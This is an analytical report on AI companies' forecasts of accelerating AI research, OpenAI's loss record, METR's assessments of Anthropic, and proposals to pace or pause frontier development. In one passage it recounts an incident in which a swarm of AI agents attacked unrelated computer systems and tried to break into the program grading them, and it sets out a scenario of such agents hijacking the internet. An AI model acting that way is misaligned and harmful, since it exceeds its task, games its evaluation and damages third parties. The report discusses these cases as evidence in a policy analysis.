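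This disagreement is evidence that Anthropic does not make its economists repeat the chief executive's forecasts. It also means the company has made public statements consistent with almost any outcome. Officials could check Amodei's numbers and McCrory's one-year expectation against what happens, but they cannot score three scenarios that have no probabilities. Readers also choose which scenario to emphasize, and the Euronews headline *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) mentions only the extreme case.

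### Reaching officials and checking the inputs

Anthropic's economists have ready access to policymakers. Korinek helped organise "We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement that more than 200 economists signed, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026). His slides for a 2026 event at the Bank of England described AI and robots as ultimately able to perform any cognitive or physical task "if we let them". The slides are evidence that officials heard his views, but not that they used his model.

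Officials who want to use the scenarios will have to wait to see clearly which is closest. Korinek and colleagues expect the evidence to improve within a year or two, but almost all of the divergence in GDP and jobs comes after 2027. Until then, the scenarios' inputs are more informative than GDP and jobs. Outsiders can follow adoption through the US Census Bureau's surveys of how many firms use AI. But the estimate of how much work AI already affects and the evidence on how much of that work is automated both come from records of how people use Claude. In its June framework, Anthropic asks for laws requiring AI developers, including itself, to report such data, because "data from a single company cannot tell the whole story".

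## OpenAI's dated research goals and published training record

Officials cannot score Anthropic's scenarios, but OpenAI has attached dates to its own research goals, and the first date has passed. In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), a reprint of an Engadget article. In a post on X that week, Altman said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that OpenAI might totally fail. "Plausible" could mean a 20 per cent chance or an 80 per cent one, so a missed date would not have proved him wrong.

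### The first deadline

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 6 September that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven (2026) had reported that standard in March, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, so OpenAI did not invent it for the announcement. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have, so a system that completed one such task in ten would meet it.

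Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. Most of the evidence concerns how much researchers use AI agents, models that work through a task on their own. By mid-August, the median user in the research organisation ran up more than $600 a day in agent use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. These figures measure use rather than success, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful.

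OpenAI also measured success, using an AI classifier to judge the results. Between January and July, agents generally improved at tasks of several difficulty levels. Yet people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, gives a later OpenAI figure. In October, agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. A month after OpenAI declared that it had its intern, agents still failed or needed help with most tasks of that length. This does not refute the claim, since the definition allows for human direction, but it suggests that the direction is substantial.

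An outsider would need the tasks, the agents' work and the classifier's error rate to check the result. Fortune (2026) could only attribute the achievement to the company's "own metrics". OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects research as a whole to speed up less than they indicate. It also says the law should require AI companies to publicly track how far they have automated their own research.

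The 2028 goal is vaguer still. According to Heaven, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center", while the September post describes an automated researcher working under human supervision. A system could meet the second description and fall well short of the first. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials revisit plans based on long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent days to each human day does not measure how much of the research is automated. High-level planning, for instance, is still a minimal fraction of what the agents produce.

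### How a roadmap can help make itself true

A dated goal gives staff a plan, but officials tend to read it as a forecast. GO-Science cites Altman's goal in its scenarios for 2030. The goal is also an appeal for money and equipment. In the October livestream, Altman said OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. Suppliers and lenders will provide that much only if they expect AI to become very valuable. A date for an automated researcher helps persuade them, and the computers they then pay for make the date easier to meet, so the forecast affects its own outcome (*reflexivity*).

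A forecast that influences its own outcome is hard to judge. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that suppliers will build the data centres a goal requires only if they believe it has at least an even chance of success. The chance is 70 per cent with the data centres and 20 per cent without them. If a company the suppliers trust announces 70 per cent, they build the data centres and the forecast is accurate. If it announces 20 per cent, they do not build them, and that forecast is accurate too. Scoring the company's record over many such goals would not reveal a fault in either policy, although the company's choice of number decides what gets built.

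Reflexivity also makes investment a weaker check on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as a useful signal because investors make informed bets with their own money. But investors who rely on OpenAI's roadmap are partly repeating its forecast, so an official who cites both the roadmap and the investment is citing sources that are not fully independent.

### Moore's law and the chip industry's shared roadmaps

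Moore's law is the best-known case of a forecast that an industry worked to fulfil. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in *Electronics* magazine that the most economical number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for a decade, taking the number from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975, when he was at Intel, he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Both companies sold chips, so Moore stood to gain if customers expected chips to keep getting cheaper.

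Chipmakers planned around Moore's law because a firm that fell behind would lose customers. No firm could keep pace alone, because every generation of chips needed new machines to print the circuits, new chemicals and new test equipment, mostly from separate suppliers. A supplier that was ready two years early had nobody to sell to, and one that was two years late held up everyone else.

In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association began gathering engineers from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories to write a fifteen-year roadmap. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined by the end of the decade. The engineers listed, year by year, the dimensions and tolerances manufacturers would have to achieve. They coloured an entry red if nobody yet knew how to manufacture to that specification, so suppliers could see where to direct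 their research and how long they had.

Early editions assumed three years between generations, but in the late 1990s the leading manufacturers cut this to about two. The forecast was too slow partly because competing firms took it seriously and raced to beat it. Their shared expectations could not remove physical limits, however. The 2001 edition predicted processors running at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010, but heat held them to around 4. The last edition appeared in 2016, when few companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

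The main difference between OpenAI's goals and the chip roadmaps is that the roadmaps were easier for others to contradict. Rivals and suppliers wrote them together, and many of them would lose money if the dates were wrong. Anyone with a good microscope could also cut open a chip and measure it. OpenAI alone defines what counts as an AI research intern and decides when it has one. It does acknowledge at least one unsolved problem, saying that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The chip roadmaps were still an industry's account of its own future. Governments that read them learned how to keep shrinking transistors, but much less about whether public money would do more good elsewhere.

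### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's next publication gave outsiders numbers to work with. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of *pretraining loss* on 22 November. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. Loss measures how badly the model does this on text held back from training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each correct token, such as "chocolate", takes the negative natural logarithm and averages the results:

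loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the sum, and one of 90 per cent adds 0.11. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other. The middle column below converts losses given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) into the geometric mean of p, a typical probability.

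| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", expected but not yet seen |

The last row is a forecast, and past losses offer limited support for it because OpenAI matched them to abilities after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

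Pachocki also wrote that an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A forecast of what could "conceivably" happen is even harder to prove wrong than Altman's forecast of what was "plausible". Huxiu reported Pachocki's forecast under a headline warning that humanity had little time left.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. A company interested only in selling its models would be unlikely to propose such limits, though publishing a loss curve that falls quickly also advertises the models.

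### METR's calculation

Two days later METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis uses OpenAI's losses for 13 models, all measured on one fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. It fits two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it would fall by 0.12 in nine months, compared with roughly 0.07 over the previous three and a quarter years.

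The acceleration is clear, but the figure of seven is sensitive to small errors because the first slope is so small. If loss had fallen by 0.03 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about five. An error of that size is possible because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new ones were 3 per cent longer on average, an equally good model would score about 0.027 worse, more than a year's progress at the old rate. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the early improvement and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI says the test set is small.

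Even if the curve is right, its cause is open to dispute. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. On this reading, the steep fall is a catch-up effect that will fade, but the fall could continue if AI is speeding up the research. gw faults METR for leaving out the catch-up explanation.

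METR checked what the published numbers imply, but it relied on OpenAI for the numbers. NICE's reviewers can rerun a drug company's model. For a comparable check, METR would need to run OpenAI's base models on text of its own choosing. It would also help to know how much computing power each model took to train, which Raschka would like to see plotted. Without that information, outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power.

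### What the choice of series leaves out

OpenAI chose both the measure and the text, which is code from its own repositories. Models are unlikely to have been trained on this code from the public web, which is an advantage. But if a developer adds more code to its training data, its models will probably improve faster on code than on other writing. OpenAI's agents also help write its software, and a new model may predict agent-written code more easily than code written by a person. A second series of measurements, on text that no AI developer wrote, would show whether either effect matters.

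Loss also doesn't measure the effects of training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. An official who followed only this series would have concluded in 2025 that progress had nearly stopped, and would now conclude that it had sped up sevenfold. Huxiu cites a METR estimate, based on a broader measure, of a much smaller acceleration, with the capabilities of Anthropic's models growing at 1.9 times the historical rate.

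In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure progress that isn't reflected in loss, using reasoning models that anyone can download. He compared the scores of models with equal loss on an index from Epoch AI, a research group that has received OpenAI funding for one of its benchmarks. At equal loss, scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading developers, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap led developers to put more effort into other methods.

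OpenAI's September post contains evidence that they would. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the workloads it analysed. Work on other models expanded to use about 85 per cent of the computing power that Astra-class models had lost.

A cap would also give developers a reason to manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give almost no probability to any token containing a Z. Loss is very high on tokens the model considers nearly impossible, so a few of them could raise the model's average loss enough to keep it within the limit. Pachocki himself had named four other weaknesses,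 including that companies are difficult to compare and that loss doesn't capture advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than none.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own record, which also shows loss falling. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica's summary, one drawback is that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train. Anthropic's record makes it less likely that OpenAI's general trend is a fluke, but Anthropic is also an AI developer reporting on itself.

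The next few models should help show whether gw or Pachocki is right, since only a catch-up would fade. But Pachocki published his forecast to win support for limits that could prevent the avalanche. If developers adopt them, loss may level off for that reason alone, making his forecast look wrong even though it worked as a warning.

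## Anthropic's account of AI that builds its successor, and the dispute over motives

Pachocki forecast faster progress and asked for limits on it. Anthropic had done much the same in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the co-founder Jack Clark. The paper discusses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors without human involvement. Favaro and Clark write that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

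Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that Anthropic hoped to reach lawmakers with the paper before they started hearing about recursive self-improvement in earnest. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, called the paper's release "arguably the most important development" in a busy month for the company.

### Three futures that differ in one respect

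In Favaro and Clark's first future, progress stalls while today's AI spreads through the economy. They suggest that research judgement may not improve with more data and computing power, in which case further progress would need a new idea. Chips or electricity could also run short, or an outside shock could cut the supply of either. Even if progress stalls, they expect major changes, since a 100-person company could increasingly do the work of 1,000 people.

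In the second future, AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Favaro and Clark expect the slowest remaining step to limit the gains, as Amdahl's law describes in computing. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Making 90 per cent of the work ten times faster would make the whole only 5.3 times faster, and even if that 90 per cent took no time at all, the whole would be only ten times faster. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

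The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which computing power sets the pace and people mostly check what the systems do. Favaro and Clark are least certain about this future when it comes to whether the systems would share human aims. Models might solve that problem themselves, or today's rare misbehaviour might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

They think the second future is the likely one. They include the stall "for completeness" but consider it unlikely, because no capability they can measure has stopped improving. They also say the stall would give governments the most time to adapt. A government that reads the paper as advice to disregard the stall would overlook the one scenario in which strict controls could prove a serious mistake, as licensing did under slow progress in the invented example.

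The paper's larger gap is that its three futures differ only in the trend, although Favaro and Clark write that the outcome depends both on whether the trend continues and on what people choose to do if it does. They discuss a deliberate slowdown later, as a recommendation. They explain what it would require but not how long it might last, what it would cost or who would bear the cost, so officials cannot test a policy against it as they can against the three futures.

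### Evidence from outside and inside the company

Some of the paper's evidence is public. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. For Anthropic's best model, that length was about four minutes in March 2024, 90 minutes a year later and 12 hours a year after that. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20 per cent success to near the maximum in fifteen months. Outsiders can rerun tests like these on any released model.

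To show how much AI is speeding up AI development, Favaro and Clark rely on records that only Anthropic holds.

| Internal evidence | Result | Who or what judged it | Anthropic's caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged into the company's codebase, May 2026 | Claude wrote more than 80% | Automatic attribution | Gaps in attribution probably make the figure too low |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | A count of lines | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain |
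| Poll of 130 research staff, March 2026 | Median estimate of 4 times the output they would have without AI | The staff themselves | The true gain was probably somewhat lower |
| The most open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76% success, up 50 points in six months | Claude | Changes in workload can shift the rate |
| 129 moments in research sessions | Claude chose the better next step in 64%, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025 | Claude, knowing how each session ended | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

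The caveats are candid, but several are in footnotes, and the introduction gives the eightfold figure without a caveat. The introduction also compares today's output with output from 2021 to 2025, whereas the main text compares it with output in 2024. Output per engineer began rising in 2025, so the two comparisons should not give the same multiple.

More code does not mean proportionately more research. Thomas Kwa of METR applies reasoning close to Amdahl's law to the eightfold rise. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work has also become faster or that engineers now produce code they would not previously have thought worthwhile. Kwa says that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.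 Favaro and Clark do describe Claude fixing problems that engineers had put off for years, which is useful but may contribute little to the next model.

The results from the research moments need even more careful reading, because when Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both results are right, Claude would beat Anthropic's researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were of the flawed kind. Favaro and Clark don't claim that it does. They use the 129 moments to compare successive models, which is fairer, although a judge from the same model family may be especially likely to favour a newer Claude's suggestions.

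Answers like those in the staff poll can be unreliable, as METR found in a randomised trial in early 2025. It gave 16 experienced software developers 246 real tasks and let them use AI on some of them. The developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they used it. Those tools are now far out of date, and in a February progress report METR (2026) described newer data on how AI accelerates developers. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about Claude in 2026, but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their time by the same proportion, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold, which is still large.

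METR also faulted an earlier Anthropic survey in its May review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). The review found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In that case, METR worried that Anthropic had overlooked a substantial acceleration, not that it had exaggerated one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

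METR then carried out an outside check, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

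METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Other analyses of the test scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

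This broadly supports Anthropic's account, and it makes the stall look less likely than it did in June. The twofold figure does not contradict the staff's fourfold estimate, because METR measured how fast the models improve, while the staff estimated their own output on their own projects. News coverage left out some of the qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning well-specified tasks in its summary.

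METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot repeat the check. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but a company could give it for withholding almost anything about its research. Readers at least know about the gap, because METR had negotiated the right to say when its findings depended on missing material.

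The assessment also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August, the public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

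In the risk report, Anthropic was arguing that the danger was still low, and a lower figure helped that argument. A company that always gained from making AI sound powerful would have published the higher possibility. In June, Anthropic's interest was the opposite, because a high figure helped the case for preparing to slow down. Anthropic may have been sincere both times.

### From a warning to draft legislation

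Favaro and Clark want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark warn that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Someone would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

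Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if such a system existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. That commits it to little for now, because nobody has built the system. Favaro and Clark argue that a pause by one company would accomplish much less and mainly change who leads. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

In September the company's chief executive made the request more urgent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them.

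Amodei builds a threat scenario from the incident. He worries that in six to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Outsiders can investigate the incident, but the step from there to control of the internet is Amodei's own extrapolation. He links to Anthropic's June paper and the company's economic scenarios for evidence on self-improvement and economic disruption, so an official who reads all three documents still gets only one company's view.

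Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of its competitors. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, had called for similar steps across the industry. He does not show that his essay caused this, but the idea had gone from a company proposal to a government document within weeks.

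The November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for the overall pace. One speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe.

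In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. Five months later, its chief executive recommended a set of policies that did not include one. His reasons may be good, but a legislature that started from his outline would focus on how to slow AI down and probably spend little time on whether to pause it.

### When the regulated company proposes the measure

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, doubts that pretraining loss, which OpenAI suggested as a measure for limiting the pace of AI, is enough on its own. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports one of his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

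Like Larsen and colleagues, Kaplan warns that developers could manipulate the figure. He also expects a limit on pretraining to push them toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. He supports this with evidence that reflects badly on Anthropic. The company has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and flawed ones appear to have contributed to some recent incidents.

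He would keep loss but add three measures: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research. This would be harder to escape than OpenAI's limit on loss alone if crossing any one of the four limits stopped a developer. But if officials weighed all four together, a developer over one limit could argue that it was within the other three.

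A company that proposes a measure usually knows how it will score and how to change that score. OpenAI had recorded loss for years before suggesting it as a measure, and Kaplan's examples use an index that Anthropic calculates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposed three more: the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the division of computing power among uses. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models, whose work was being measured, supplied the ratings behind that estimate.

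Yet regulators who ignore the companies can also choose badly. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on advanced AI. Some of those models advanced the state of the art. Public estimates of Claude's computing power had typically been too high, so lawmakers would have had difficulty learning from outside the company that these models fell below the threshold.

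Dean and Larsen (2026), who work outside the companies, propose a measure that is harder to manipulate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Developers would log every job their chips run and limit the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, which falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent in the paper's example. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their method too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried hard to get round it.

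Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capabilities work that still applies if companies relabel their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that developers can still use computing power for safety, but they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds AI up. A company writing its own definition would have reason to prefer one that misses some of the work that speeds AI up.

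Someone also has to enforce the limit, and Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki named no adjudicator for OpenAI's proposal. They think a competent third party could fairly easily assemble one set of text for testing every developer, so the companies would no longer choose the text themselves.

### Three suspicions about the warnings

Critics have suggested three commercial motives for the warnings. The first is to advertise the product, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also seem capable of doing office work. The second is to distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third is to bring about rules that only a few large companies can meet, which would shut out their rivals.

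Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three "clearly false". Scott Alexander, a blogger, helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, so he shares many of the fears he defends. He first replies that experts without company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He also lists people who left AI companies to raise the alarm, some of whom risked a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024.

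One of Alexander's examples is weaker than he suggests. He presents Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as having no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Hinton is better evidence that insiders stay worried after they leave. The survey supports Alexander more strongly, though its questions were about the danger of AI in general, so a researcher who fears extinction may still doubt that self-improvement is close or that Anthropic has the right remedy.

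Alexander's second reply is that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that competing developers might neglect safety and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI labs coordinating with an international body. The September plan resembles that proposal, so Amodei did not invent the idea to suit the company he later founded.

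This is good evidence that Amodei believes the warnings. Dave Karpf, one of his sharper critics, grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the concern is genuine but argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic. Amodei wants the law to require tests and audits that the company already carries out. He cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf notes that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also expects evaluators who work beside far better-paid Anthropic employees to apply for jobs there, and he quotes another critic who says Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

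METR's record partly counters this criticism. It published a review that found Anthropic's February report inadequate, and it disclosed the autumn redactions. A captured evaluator would probably have done neither. But METR could not make Anthropic release the evidence, which is the weakness Karpf has in mind.

A slowdown that applies equally to every developer could still favour the company in front. If a rival is three months behind and every developer then moves at half speed, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader keeps the best product for twice as long. But the leader also gives up sales from better models and the chance to pull further ahead. Karpf himself reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, two of Anthropic's main competitors, responded favourably to the plan, so they probably did not see it as a scheme against them.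 Smaller firms that cannot afford auditors might still lose. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, rules that help large companies amount to regulatory capture only if they also harm the public.

### The warnings and the share sale

Alexander's third reply is that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Comments by investors and analysts shortly before Anthropic's share sale support him less than one might expect. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, the S&P analyst Naveen Sarma said that investors did not care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought that the danger, if anything, helped AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. He said the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the meetings where a company presents itself to investors before its initial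 public offering.

Paul Kedrosky said some other investors feared that such talk could lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their holdings. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert worried more about ordinary security failures than about the end of humanity. None of these people said why Anthropic had issued its warnings. Their remarks show only that a company could expect the warnings to do its share price little harm and possibly some good.

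Anthropic's timing invited suspicion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Amodei's first essay followed in September, two months before the initial public offering. The offering, on 19 November, raised about $81 billion and was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press.

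Anthropic's warnings began years before it had shares to sell, and Kaplan's post appeared 15 days after the sale. This timing counts against the charge that Anthropic invented the danger to sell shares, because such warnings should have begun when there were shares to sell and faded afterwards. Anthropic could still have chosen when to publish, and how much publicity to seek, with investors in mind, since a listed company has a share price to support even after the sale.

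Timing cannot settle that version, because the same development could explain both the warnings and the sale. If AI began to speed up AI research in late 2025 and 2026, as METR found, Anthropic became more valuable in the same months that its staff had more reason to worry. The company's sacrifices are better evidence. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. In his November essay, Amodei responds to such doubts by saying that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The proposed wait before using a much stronger model would be a real sacrifice, especially if Anthropic waited and its competitors did not.

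### Sincere authors still choose the futures

*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June paper. Alexander's evidence is almost entirely about the beliefs. It gives good reason to reject the idea of a plot, but officials who accept his whole case would still need to ask why the paper offers these three futures.

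Sincere belief may even narrow the list of scenarios. People who have feared rapid AI progress since 2013 are more likely than others to found or join a company that prepares for it, and once there they watch its models improve. They need no commercial motive to treat a stall in progress as a formality. Outside readers could have objected, as they did to Anthropic's economic model, but Favaro and Clark thank 17 people for feedback without identifying any as an outside reviewer.

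Events since June have favoured Favaro and Clark's view of the trend, and officials would be unwise to plan mainly for a stall. Leaving out a deliberate slowdown is harder to defend, because Anthropic went on to recommend one. To be usable, that fourth scenario would need to specify how long the slowdown lasts, which companies may keep training, what happens to their customers and investors, and what governments do if someone cheats. Favaro and Clark promised to hold discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies and to publish the results. Those discussions would be a good place to draft the scenario, provided that someone other than an AI developer drafts it.

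## Company safety frameworks and the threats that regulators adopted

A deliberate slowdown needs a trigger, and AI developers have been writing their own in documents called *safety frameworks*. In its framework, a company names the dangerous abilities it tests its models for, sets a threshold for each and describes how it will respond if a model crosses one. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

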